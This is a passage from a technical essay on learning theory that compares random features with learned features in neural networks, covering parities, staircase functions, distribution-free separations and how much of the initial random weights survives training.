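Only the second term depends on the unknown direction w*. At any moment in training, ∂N/∂θ is a fixed function of x, so its inner product with ψ(w*·x) is exponentially small for almost every w*, by the bound from the random-feature proof. The gradient therefore hardly depends on w*. Estimating it from n examples adds an error of order 1/√n, which is larger than the part that depends on w* unless n is exponential in d. Training then takes practically the same path for almost every w*, and the final network can match only a few of the possible waves.

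This agrees with a remark by Yehudai and Shamir that, even for Gaussian inputs, gradient methods will likely fail for some Lipschitz activation functions, and ψ is Lipschitz. The argument covers only algorithms that use noisy averages over the data, and an algorithm could in principle learn more from individual examples. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, cite proofs that gradient descent can emulate essentially any efficient learning algorithm if the network's design is unrestricted, although the networks in those proofs are very different from ordinary ones.

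ψ is therefore weak evidence that the trained change ΔW can do things that W0 cannot. An ordinary network would probably contain ψ in neither.

### Parities

Parities of k bits pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The counting argument that limits how much a random feature can contribute also limits how much we can learn from a gradient. A function of mean square 1 has a squared correlation of at most about 1/C(d, k) with a typical parity, while estimating that correlation from n examples leaves a squared error of about 1/n. Finding the right k bits therefore takes on the order of C(d, k) examples, that many separate attempts, or some combination of the two.

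Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, make this precise for learners that see only approximate averages of the label times some function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared error is roughly such a learner. Learning a parity of k bits this way takes computation of order d^k. They also mention a common belief that any algorithm needs about this much running time to learn parities from noisy labels.

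The computation needed for the search is therefore comparable to the number of random features that the lower bound requires, although the trained network can be far smaller.

The difficulty of training depends on the inputs being uniformly random bits. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) cite a 2020 result by Daniely and Malach in which gradient descent learns sparse parities efficiently because an unbalanced input distribution skews the gradient towards the relevant bits. For example, suppose each bit is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, so its average is 1/2. The product of three bits then has covariance 3/16 with each of those three bits and zero with every other bit. At d = 100, about 500 examples are enough to tell the three bits from the others.

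### How one gradient step finds the relevant directions

Damian and colleagues study polynomials of degree p that depend on only r of the d input directions, with r much smaller than d. The target is f(x) = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), the inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are noisy. Kernel machines and random features gain nothing from the small r and need on the order of d^p examples. A trained two-layer ReLU network needs on the order of

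d²r + d·r^p,

apart from logarithms and a factor for how unevenly the target depends on its r directions. For d = 1,000, r = 3 and p = 5, this is about 3 million examples against 10¹⁵.

The training procedure has four stages:

1. Subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with enough weight decay (a pull towards zero) to cancel their starting values exactly.
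3. Redraw the biases from a normal distribution.
4. Train only the readout, again with weight decay.

The second stage finds the directions. The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the network's output is zero and the error is simply the target. For a neuron with readout weight a and weight vector w, the gradient averaged over all inputs is −2a times the average of f(x)x over inputs with w·x ≥ 0, counting all other inputs as zero. A random w has only a small overlap, of about 1/√d, with any fixed direction. Damian and colleagues expand the average in powers of this overlap and find that

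gradient ≈ −2a·Hw/√(2π).

H is the average of the target's Hessian, the d × d matrix of its second derivatives. Since f changes only along the directions u₁, …, u_r, multiplying any vector by H gives a vector in their span. A single step therefore turns every neuron towards these directions.

For the target (x₁² − 1)/√2, the only nonzero second derivative is √2, along x₁, so Hw is √2·w₁ along the first axis. A random neuron with a slightly positive w₁ is on a little more often when x₁ is positive. Large positive values of x₁ therefore outweigh large negative ones among the inputs that switch it on, and the average of f(x)x over those inputs tilts towards positive x₁. With a slightly negative w₁, the average tilts the other way. If w were exactly zero, there would be no imbalance and no gradient, so the random start matters here.

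The d² term comes from noise in the gradient. Hw has a length of about 1/√d, and estimating the gradient from n examples gives an error of about √(d/n), which is smaller than Hw only when n exceeds d². After the step, the readout has to fit a polynomial in r dimensions, which takes a width of order r^p instead of d^p. The factor d in d·r^p arises because both stages use the same examples, and using fresh examples for the readout removes it.

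The proof implies little directly about leftover random weights, because weight decay in the second stage deletes W0. The random start affects the result only through the products Hw, which spread the neurons over the relevant directions.

In an experiment with d = 10, the target varied along a single direction, and its mean square was half quadratic and half degree 4. Random features and a lazy network fitted only the quadratic half. The trained network's error fell from 1 to nearly zero without levelling off at one half, even at a width of 100.

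The learned directions also carry over to new tasks. After training on one target, Damian and colleagues kept the hidden layer and refitted the readout to a cubic along the same direction. If the first task had supplied at least d² examples, the refitted network did better than predicting zero with a number of new examples that does not grow with d. If the first task had supplied fewer, the network needed about d³ new examples, like a kernel machine. The LessWrong post about lazy networks had predicted that such networks would fail at this kind of transfer.

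### Random biases supply the shape

When the target depends on one direction u, every weight vector after the step is a multiple of u. If all the biases were zero, every neuron would bend at u·x = 0, and the readout could produce only functions with one slope on each side of that point. The redrawn biases put the bends at different values of u·x.

Damian and colleagues show that this is enough for any polynomial. Let a be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let b be uniform between −1 and 1, and write t for u·x, suitably scaled. For every power k there is a bounded function v(a, b) for which

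E[v(a, b)·max(0, at + b)] = t^k whenever |t| ≤ 1.

The function v is 6b for k = 0 and 2a for k = 1. For higher powers, it is proportional to the second derivative of t^k at the bend, plus corrections for the constant and linear parts. Normally distributed biases work too. A readout over enough random biases approximates this average, so the last stage is a random-feature model in one dimension. The lower bounds are weak in one dimension because their size depends on the number of dimensions.

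Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks*, train the direction and the readout together. All the neurons in their network share one trained direction θ, but each keeps its own random sign and bias. The width the network needs depends on the smoothness of the target curve and not on d. This architecture is simpler than an ordinary hidden layer, where each neuron has its own direction, but it clearly separates finding u from fitting the curve. Training searches d dimensions for u, and the frozen random signs and biases supply the features that the readout combines to fit the curve.

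### Targets that hide their directions

The gradient step works only if H has rank r, which means the target must curve, on average, along every relevant direction. The cubic x₁³ − 3x₁ fails this condition because its second derivative, 6x₁, averages to zero, so the leading term of the gradient vanishes.

Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. For every degree p, Damian and colleagues give polynomials that depend on a single direction. A learner that uses approximate correlations can find these polynomials only if the correlations are accurate to about d^(−p/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the error in a correlation is about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, this corresponds to d^(p/2) examples. They call this last step heuristic because the proof allows worst-case errors, whereas sampling errors are random.

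Bietti and colleagues bound the number of examples training needs using the information exponent s. This is the lowest degree above zero that appears when the target curve is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on). Training starts with an overlap of about 1/√d between θ and u, and the error depends on θ only through powers of this overlap, the lowest of which is s. They prove that about d^s examples are enough when s is at least 3.

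If the target is a single Hermite polynomial of degree p, then s = p, and this guarantee gives the same power of d as for a kernel machine. Training reduces the number of examples needed when the target has a low-degree part that reveals the direction and a high-degree part that fixed features would need too many examples to fit.

### Staircases

Abbe and colleagues show the same effect with two functions of uniformly random bits,

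x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the learner does not know which three of the d bits matter. Any linear method over fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either one. Stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network learns the second from on the order of d examples, but not the first.

To see why, consider a neuron σ(w·x) with a smooth σ and weights close to zero. Early in training the network's output is negligible, and the push on weight wᵢ is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x), where y is the label and

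σ′(w·x) ≈ σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·x) + ½σ‴(0)(w·x)².

For the staircase, the constant term contributes the average of y·xᵢ, which is 1 for x₁ and zero for every other bit, so w₁ grows. The linear term then contains w₁x₁, and since y·x₁x₂ averages 1, w₂ starts to grow too. Once both weights are sizeable, the quadratic term contains w₁w₂x₁x₂, which makes w₃ grow. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the constant and linear terms contribute nothing. The push on w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃, which is close to zero, and the same holds for the other two weights, so none of them starts to grow.

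A function has the merged-staircase property if its products of bits can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because its last product adds two bits at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that when each neuron's output is divided by the width, training can learn a function from on the order of d examples only if the function has this property. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients, though training still fails on some symmetric functions that have it. If the staircase slowly gets longer as d grows, training still needs only a polynomial number of examples, while every linear method needs a superpolynomial number.

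At d = 100, a layer of 10,000 random neurons misses on average at least 94% of the product x₁x₂x₃. This product makes up one third of the staircase's mean square, so the layer's average relative error on the staircase is at least 0.31, even if it fits the other two terms well.

The necessity result depends on its setting. Damian and colleagues point out that two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of x₁x₂ from on the order of d examples, even though x₁x₂ lacks the property. They attribute the difference to the hidden weights, which effectively start at zero in the staircase analysis.

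Joshi and colleagues extend the theory to larger leaps. If some step must add k new bits at once, learning with squared error takes on the order of d^k queries. They compare a four-step staircase with the sum of all four three-bit products of four bits. The table gives the order of the number of queries. A single round of queries roughly corresponds to one gradient step, and many rounds to many steps.

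| Target | Squared error, many rounds | Squared error, one round | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step staircase | d | d⁴ | d |
| Sum of four triple products | d³ | d³ | d |

The last column shows that part of the difficulty comes from the squared error. The sum of triple products is uncorrelated with each of its four bits. With absolute error, the first gradient depends on the label's sign instead of its value, and the average product of this sign with each relevant bit is −1/8. Switching to absolute error does not help with a parity, because its label is already a sign. Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that several gradient steps on the same batch of examples can do better than these counts allow, even with squared error.

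*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) assumes that each training example comes with many labels, which can serve as intermediate steps for a deep network. The simplest labels are thresholds of low-degree polynomials in the input, and each of the others is a similar function of simpler labels. Training a residual network layer by layer learns all of them with polynomially many examples, without being told which labels are simple. For any circuit of polynomial size, some hierarchy of this kind includes the circuit's output as a label. But the result depends on the supplied labels, because without them the final label could be a cryptographic function, which Daniely considers likely intractable to learn from examples of that label alone.

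### Kernels that adapt

The gain does not depend on training neurons. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) finds the relevant directions with an ordinary kernel machine. The method fits the machine to the data, computes the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, and averages the outer product of each gradient with itself. The r leading eigenvectors of the resulting d × d matrix estimate the relevant directions.

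The estimate of the relevant directions can be good while the predictions are still poor. Suppose the target is t + (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24, with t = u·x. Predicting it accurately with a fixed kernel takes on the order of d⁴ examples. But u can be recovered from the linear part alone, which takes only slightly more than d examples. In general, the number of examples needed to recover all r relevant directions depends on how many degrees of the target must be included before they involve all r. The theorem assumes that the inputs are random bits and that the relevant directions are not too concentrated on a few coordinates.

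The recursive feature machine uses the matrix to stretch the inputs along the estimated directions, then fits the kernel again. Zhu and colleagues prove that one round stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged, but they only conjecture how much the second fit gains. In their experiments at d = 100, the first fit found the directions before its predictions were accurate, and further rounds improved both substantially.

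An adaptive kernel does not contradict the lower bounds, because after the first round its features depend on the target and are effectively learned. But the first fit uses only fixed features, and its gradients already contain the directions needed for the next round. Fixed features that fit the target poorly can therefore still help find better features.

### How far the features move

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that measures of how much training changes the hidden layers show the strength of feature learning but not its quality. They define quality as the error of the corresponding lazy kernel machine minus the error of the trained network.

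The test compared training on true labels with training on randomly shuffled ones, from which a network cannot learn anything useful about new inputs. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the tangent features changed by a similar amount in both cases. On functions with the merged-staircase property, they changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. Rescaling the network's output removed this difference and hardly affected the error on new inputs. A measure of how few last-layer features account for the output also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

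In the same experiments, trained networks outperformed their lazy kernels on the staircase functions by orders of magnitude once they had more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide network and its kernel had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples. The size of ΔW is therefore poor evidence of whether training found better features than the random ones.

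## Whether the gap depends on the input distribution

Most of the gaps so far hold for one input distribution, such as a standard Gaussian or uniformly random bits. Gradient descent learns a staircase on uniform bits, but the proof doesn't cover correlated bits. A distribution-free learner must reach a small error on every target in a class under every input distribution, without knowing the distribution in advance. For example, gradient descent can learn parities of a few bits when the bits are unbalanced, but a distribution-free learner would also have to learn them on uniform bits.

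If learned features had no advantage under this requirement, the gaps would come entirely from favourable combinations of target and input distribution. We would then need to know a lot about a layer's inputs to judge what W0 could contribute there.

### From gradient descent to random features

*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) argues that the advantage largely disappears. The paper considers any model with p parameters and outputs between −1 and 1, trained for T steps. Each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples, clips every entry to the range from −1 to 1, and rounds it to a multiple of c, the gradient precision. The batch must contain at least on the order of log(Tp)/c² examples.

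Suppose this procedure reaches an expected loss (half the squared error) of at most 1/10 for every target in a class and every input distribution. Then, by the theorem, random features can approximate most functions in the class, using a number of features at most polynomial in Tp/c².

"Most" is measured under a prior, a probability distribution over the targets that is fixed before anyone chooses the features. The features can be chosen to fit the prior and may fail on a share δ of the targets. A target is "approximated" if the sign of the best readout is wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs, averaged over the draw of the features. Both δ and ε can be any positive constants. The theorem covers classification but not squared error.

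The first of the proof's four steps replaces gradient descent with a statistical query algorithm. Every entry of a gradient is an average over the data, so T training steps with p entries each amount to Tp queries. A 2021 theorem by Abbe, Kamath and colleagues shows that query answers accurate to within c/8 are enough to imitate the training.

The next step bounds the class's statistical query dimension D, the number of nearly uncorrelated functions it contains. Nearly uncorrelated here means that the average product of any two of these functions is at most 1/D in size, and D is measured on the input distribution that makes it largest. By a 1994 theorem of Blum and colleagues, a learner that makes k queries with tolerance τ can succeed only if D is less than (2k + 1)/τ². Substituting k = Tp and τ = c/8 gives an upper bound on D of about 128·Tp/c².

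Karchmer and Malach show that the mean squared correlation between two functions f and g drawn at random from the prior is at least of order 1/D⁸. So if D is small, g can serve as a random feature for the target f, because either g or −g predicts f slightly better than chance and the readout can supply the sign.

The last step is boosting, a standard way to combine many weak predictors into an accurate one. AdaBoost repeatedly picks a feature that does slightly better than chance, then puts more weight on the inputs that the combination still gets wrong. With an advantage of order 1/D⁸, AdaBoost needs about D¹⁶ useful features, and finding each one takes about D⁸ random draws, for a total of about D²⁴ draws.

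This is polynomial, but it is not useful for estimating practical sizes. For a model with a million parameters, 10,000 steps and c = 0.01, the limit on D is about 10¹⁶ and the number of features exceeds 10³⁸⁶.

The limit on precision is essential. If c is below 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, specially designed networks can emulate learners that find parities by solving linear equations, and random features cannot approximate most parities.

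### A gap in the boosting step

The proof shows that, for any one input distribution, a random g helps with most targets. But the targets it does not help with can differ between distributions, and boosting produces distributions that depend on the target. The proof does not rule out that, for every target, there is some distribution on which a random g does not help.

This can happen even with a small class of targets. Suppose the possible inputs are numbered from 1 to n, and each target is 1 at a single input and −1 at all others, with every target equally likely. The statistical query dimension is at most 5, so the number of features needed should not depend on n. Suppose the target is 1 at input i, and the input distribution puts half its weight on i and spreads the rest evenly over the other inputs. Unless the draw includes the target itself, every random g has the same value at i as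 at all the inputs that no g singles out. No readout can separate i from those inputs, so the error stays close to one half until the number of features is comparable to n.

The features 1, j and j², where j is the input's index, are enough for this class, since 1/2 − (j − i)² is positive only at j = i. The class therefore does not refute the theorem. But the random features in the proof do not always work, so the theorem needs a further argument before one can rely on it.

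### The open problem

In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed two related questions at the learning theory conference COLT. The first is whether a class that a statistical query algorithm can learn under every distribution must have low dimension complexity, meaning that a small number of fixed features is enough for exact linear classification. The second is whether a linear model can learn anything that gradient descent on a "benign" neural network can learn under every distribution.

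"Benign" excludes networks built to simulate some other algorithm. Such a network can learn parities, which have exponential dimension complexity, so it would settle the question, but we would learn nothing from it about ordinary training.

Two preprints from September and October 2026 answer these questions using the same class of functions, and both conclude that low dimension complexity does not follow.

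### An OR of ANDs

The input has m³ bits, split into m blocks of m² bits each. With m = 10, that is ten blocks of 100 bits. Each block has its own condition, such as "bit 3 is 1, bit 8 is 0 and bit 40 is 1", which is an AND of literals (bits or their negations). The target is 1 if at least one block satisfies its condition, and −1 otherwise. The learner is given the blocks but not the conditions.

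In *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, Patel (2026) uses a 2010 theorem by Razborov and Sherstov to show that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

The learning algorithm combines recent work on single ANDs with boosting. If one label is clearly more common, always guessing that label beats chance. Otherwise the target is 1 on nearly half the inputs, so at least one block's AND holds with probability at least 1/(3m). The label is 1 whenever that AND holds, so predicting 1 when it holds and −1 otherwise is correct on every input labelled −1 and on some labelled 1. This predictor's advantage over chance is at least 1/(5m).

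A 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren finds a predictor almost as good as the best AND on a block, even though the other blocks also affect the labels. It needs about 2^(N^(1/3)) queries on N bits, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Here N = m², so it needs about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries. Boosting then reduces the error to 1%. Unlike Karchmer and Malach's random features, this weak learner works for every target under every distribution, so it still works when boosting changes the distribution.

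Both 2^(m^(2/3)) and 2^(cm) grow faster than any polynomial in the input size m³, so Patel lets the target depend on only about (log n)^(9/2) of n bits. The number of queries is then polynomial in n, while the dimension complexity is superpolynomial, roughly n^(√(log n)).

This answers the question about statistical queries, but not the one about neural networks, because the algorithm runs specialised procedures that no network carries out in training. Statistical queries are also an imperfect model of gradient descent. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) therefore develops a separate framework for the limits of stochastic gradient descent.

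### One noisy step on a very wide network

In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) shows that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. The hidden layer has J neurons for each block, and each receives only that block's m² bits and their negations. Exactly m² of these 2m² literals are true on any input. The initial weights are small and Gaussian, and the biases are uniform between −2m² and 2m².

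Training has two stages:

1. Compute the gradient of the logistic loss on a batch of B examples, adding fresh Gaussian noise to every hidden bias for every example. Then move each hidden weight and bias by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leave it alone if its derivative is zero.
2. Fix the hidden layer and train the readout by stochastic gradient descent on new examples, without noise.

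The second stage is a convex problem, so the difficulty lies in showing that a single step produces good features. The noise and the width together make this possible. A ReLU neuron has no gradient on an example that leaves it switched off, so the noise on its bias determines which examples influence it. Suppose that the noise happens to switch a neuron on for a small set U of examples labelled 1, and off for all the others. If its readout weight is positive, the step adds 1 to the weight of every literal that is true in at least one example in U. The weights of the remaining literals, which form a set Z, keep their starting values. After the step, the input to the ReLU is

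b − (number of true literals in Z) + w₀·x,

where b is the starting bias plus m² + 1, and w₀ is the vector of starting weights for that neuron. The neuron has become a counter.

The count is informative if every example in U satisfies the block's AND. Each literal in the AND is then true throughout U, so its negation is false throughout U and belongs to Z. An input satisfies the AND exactly when none of these negations is true. Z also contains irrelevant literals, but a good choice of U leaves few of them true on most inputs that satisfy the AND. U starts empty, so Z starts with all 2m² literals. Whenever an example in the batch satisfies the AND but has more than r true literals in Z, it is added to U. Each addition removes more than r literals from Z, so the process stops after fewer than 2m²/r additions. With a large enough batch, nearly all inputs that satisfy the AND then have at most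 r true literals in Z, whatever the input distribution.

The training algorithm doesn't carry out this construction, but relies on some neuron in a wide enough layer receiving noise that singles out the right U. That neuron must also start with a suitable bias, a short weight vector and a positive readout weight. A given neuron meets all these conditions with probability at least exp(−O(m^(2/3) log(m/ε))), where ε is the permitted error rate, and J is large enough to compensate for how small this probability is. The layer in effect tries every small set of positive examples at once, and the readout then selects the neurons it needs. This is closer to a brute-force search than to learning the staircase one bit at a time.

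### What the starting weights contribute

Counting the true literals in Z is not enough, because an input with a low count may still violate the AND. For inputs with a count of at most r, a polynomial with degree of order √r·log(m/ε) can distinguish those that satisfy the AND from those that violate it. It equals 1 if none of the relevant negations is true and is close to 0 if between 1 and r of them are.

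Barzilai builds this polynomial from the random starting weights. The construction alternately adds and subtracts the outputs of counters that share Z and w₀ but have biases half a unit apart. If the count is at most r, the result is max(0, w₀·x) plus a term that depends only on the count; otherwise it is zero. The readout weights average to zero over the random draw of w₀, so the count-only term cancels. This leaves random ReLU features that the learned counter switches on or off, and a readout of many such features can form the polynomial.

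The proof therefore uses W0 for an essential part of the computation, even though the network also has learned features and the starting weights are small. The step changes many weights by 1, while the starting weights have a standard deviation well below 1/m², and in these neurons w₀·x never exceeds 1/16. The construction shows only that a good readout of this kind exists, and the second stage may find a different one that works equally well. The random features also still require a width exponential in the degree of the polynomial.

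Singling out U adds about m²/r to the logarithm of the width, and the polynomial adds about √r. Choosing the cutoff r close to m^(4/3) balances these two terms, making each about m^(2/3).

### How large the gap is

The number of parameters times the number of examples is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

and the training time is of the same order. The dimension complexity is at least 2^(cm), which is eventually far larger. In terms of a time budget R, the network can learn a class whose dimension complexity is at least R to a power of order (log R)^(1/3). No polynomial in R is that large.

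The gap appears only at enormous sizes. If every unspecified constant were 1 and ε were 0.1, the bound on training time would fall below 2^m only for m above about 300 million, when the input has more than 10²⁵ bits. The constants in the proof are much less favourable, because the logarithm of the width contains the cube of a constant that is at least 960.

The architecture also contains information about the task, because each neuron receives only one block as input. The comparison with linear models is still fair, since the lower bound covers every set of fixed features, including those designed around the blocks. But the result leaves open whether a fully connected network could learn the blocks. Whether one step with injected noise and equal-sized updates counts as benign training is a matter of judgement. Barzilai considers the algorithm natural and the question settled, but leaves open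 whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without injected noise can produce a similar gap.

### Exact and approximate representation

Karchmer and Malach measure something different from the two preprints, which is why their conclusions seem to conflict. The table compares dimension complexity with two relaxed versions of it.

| Measure | Functions covered | Errors allowed | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
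| Dimension complexity | Every function in the class | None, on any input | One fixed set |
| Probabilistic version (Kamath and colleagues) | Every function in the class | An expected share ε, under any input distribution | Random |
| Average version (Karchmer and Malach) | All but a share δ, under a given prior | An expected share ε, under any input distribution | Random, and may suit the prior |

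As the class that Kamath and colleagues constructed shows, a lower bound on dimension complexity implies no lower bound on the other two.

The preprints' comparison is therefore uneven. The trained network may misclassify a share ε of the inputs, while the linear model must classify every input correctly for every function in the class. Neither preprint shows that random features would need more than about 2^(m^(2/3)) neurons if they could also misclassify a share ε of the inputs.

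Patel's algorithm uses about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries with a tolerance of about 2^(−m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The class therefore has a statistical query dimension of at most 2 to a power of about m^(2/3). Karchmer and Malach's bound raises this dimension to the 24th power, which only multiplies the exponent by 24. If the bound is correct, a number of random features polynomial in the number of queries would approximate most of the class, so the two results could both be true.

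Approximation is the more relevant standard for leftover random weights, because later layers rarely need an exact copy of a function. The preprints show that learned features can have an advantage over exact linear representation that does not depend on the input distribution, but this is weak evidence that W0 could not supply a good approximation.

### An earlier claim for residual networks

Barzilai writes that all earlier proofs of an advantage assume a specific input distribution, and lists a 2019 paper among them that claims the opposite. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, describe their result as distribution-free. They study targets of the form

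H(x) = F(x) + α·G(F(x)),

where F and G are smooth functions that small two-layer networks can represent, and α is a small number. The learner is a three-layer residual network, which adds the output of one hidden layer to that of the next. While the lower layer learns F, the upper layer learns G with F as its input. If F consists of two linear functions and G is a polynomial of degree 10, this takes on the order of d examples for a fixed α, whereas a kernel machine has to treat G(F(x)) as an unknown polynomial of degree 10 in d variables.

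For every distribution of inputs of length 1, training reaches a loss (half the squared error) of about α⁴, provided that F(x) also has length 1. The lower bound for fixed features concerns particular, fairly simple distributions. On these, a linear model over fixed features has a loss above α² for at least 99% of the targets, even if the number of features is the square of the network's training time. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this bound has to depend on the distribution, because both methods learn easily if, for example, only a few input coordinates ever vary.

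Barzilai's description therefore fits only the negative half. One bad distribution is enough to show that fixed features fail at a distribution-free task, because such a task requires success under every distribution. By this standard, Allen-Zhu and Li had already proved a distribution-free advantage.

Their advantage, however, concerns real-valued outputs, and the fixed features may fit F well and miss only the small correction. With α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that they leave a relative error of about 2%, compared with a few hundredths of a percent for the network. The proven gap in computation is also polynomial, whereas Barzilai's gap for classification is superpolynomial. But the 2019 lower bound allows the fixed features some error and covers nearly all the targets, so it is more informative about approximation than a bound on dimension complexity.

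## Whether the theorems apply to leftover random weights in a trained model

The lower bounds limit what W0 contributes to a trained network only as far as their assumptions hold in that network. They assume that the features are independent of the target, that only a linear readout adapts, that the inputs spread over all directions, and that the readout must reach a stated accuracy. They also concern models whose hidden weights stay fixed during training, so applying them to W0 requires a further argument.

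### How much of the random start survives

Many developers train language models with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) writes the final weights as

c·W0 + (a sum of shrunken updates), with c = Πₜ (1 − γₜλ),

where γₜ is the learning rate at step t and λ is the weight decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), λ is typically 0.1 for language models. If the learning rate averages 0.0003, c is about 0.74 after 10,000 steps, 0.05 after 100,000 and 3 × 10⁻⁷ after 500,000.

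*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* applies the formula to three training schedules. In a model with 124 million parameters, some of W0 remains at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training decay to about zero. The same happens to the updates from the first 10% in Llama 3 405B, if its weight decay was 0.1. W0 decays for longer than any update, so almost none of it can remain in either of these two larger models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) also describes the influence of the initialization as decaying exponentially under AdamW.

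Weight decay also affects how to separate the random part from the learned part. We write the trained weights as W = cW0 + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of the updates and c = 1 if there is no weight decay. The difference W − W0 equals ΔW − (1 − c)W0, so when c is close to zero, subtracting all of W0 adds noise instead of removing it.

W0 can still influence the network after its direct share has gone, because it affected the early updates, which affected the later ones. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured one such influence in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by varying the scale of the starting weights in image networks. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted its training data. Accuracy varied across scales by 4.3 percentage points with Adam and by zero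 with a well-tuned standard recipe. The Adam runs used no weight decay, so all of W0 was still in the final weights. Accuracy can therefore be almost independent of the scale of W0 even if the network relies on W0's particular values.

### Three places where random weights can remain

The table compares the assumptions with three situations. It omits the required accuracy because that depends on how much error later layers tolerate, which varies from function to function.

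| Assumption | Neurons that training never moved | W0 inside neurons that moved | A nearly random layer behind trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features independent of the target | Holds in the first hidden layer | Fails, because ΔW depends on both W0 and the data | Holds for the weights but not for the features |
| Only a linear readout adapts | Holds for the layer's output, but later layers can process it further | Fails, because the hidden weights adapt too | Fails, because earlier layers adapt too |
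| Inputs spread over all directions | Depends on the data | Depends on the layer | Fails if earlier layers concentrate their outputs |

The theorems apply most closely to neurons whose weights never changed during training. Ordinary training changes the weights of almost every active neuron, so these are mainly neurons that a designer has frozen. In the first hidden layer, they are random features in the strict sense. In deeper layers, as He and colleagues point out, a frozen neuron's output may still change because training changes the layers before it.

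When training has moved a neuron, its random and learned parts share one nonlinearity. For a ReLU neuron, let m be the contribution of the trained change and the bias on some input x, and let s be the standard deviation of cw₀·x over fresh draws of the starting weights w₀. Averaged over Gaussian draws, the neuron's output is

m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the corresponding cumulative probability. This is a ReLU with a rounded corner. On average, then, W0 only smooths the function that the learned weights compute. Anything that W0 computes by virtue of its particular values is in the difference between the actual neuron and this average.

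That difference may be harmless. If 100 neurons have the same learned part and equal readout weights, their random differences partly cancel, which cuts the noise relative to the signal to a tenth of a single neuron's. W0 then acts only as noise. But training may well have fitted the readout to those differences, and then they would not cancel.

### Where independence fails

In a lower bound for random features, the target is fixed before the features are drawn. In a trained network, W0 is drawn first, and training then determines which functions the later layers use.

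Every draw of W0 computes some functions exactly, namely the linear combinations of its own features. The theorems show that a function specified in advance is unlikely to be close to any of these combinations, but they don't rule out that the combinations are useful to a network whose task can be done in many ways.

Most of these combinations look like random functions, which limits their uses, but they could plausibly help tell inputs apart. A readout of 16,384 random features can usually assign arbitrary values to roughly that many specific inputs, because fitting n values takes about n coefficients. The lower bounds apply to error averaged over the whole input distribution, so they do not rule out such a fit.

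Training also adapts the hidden weights to W0. Only examples that activate a ReLU neuron update its weights, and W0 initially determines which examples those are. Training can also cancel an unhelpful part of W0. If a neuron's random weights respond to an irrelevant direction v, gradient descent can add an equal and opposite response to ΔW. ΔW alone then appears to detect v, although the whole neuron does not respond to it.

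When a nearly random layer receives its inputs from trained layers, its weights can be independent of the task even though its inputs depend on it. This was the case in the random transformers that learned modular addition.

### One large gradient step

Theorists can precisely describe the mixture of random and learned weights after a single gradient step. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a two-layer network whose width N, input dimension d and number of examples n all grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and each neuron starts with a weight vector of length about 1. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden weights, then fits the readout to new examples.

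The gradient for neuron i is proportional to aᵢ times the average of y·x·σ′(wᵢ·x), where y is the label and aᵢ is the starting readout weight. Split the slope σ′(wᵢ·x) into its average μ₁ and a remainder. The average part moves every neuron along the same vector,

v = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ,

and the remainder is comparatively small. After the step, the weight vector of neuron i is therefore approximately

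wᵢ + ημ₁aᵢ·v,

where η is the step size. As a matrix, the change has rank one, meaning that a single input direction and one coefficient per neuron describe it completely. For Gaussian inputs, v is an estimate of the linear part of the target.

Since aᵢ is typically about 1/√N, the step size η determines whether this change matters. If η stays constant as the width grows, each neuron moves by only about 1/√N of its length. Ba and colleagues prove that the new features are then better than the original random ones but still can't beat the best linear function of the input. If η grows like √N, the change is about as large as the random weights, and for some targets that depend on one direction, the trained features do better than any linear function. Ordinary random features and many kernel machines cannot do this when n, d and N are proportional.

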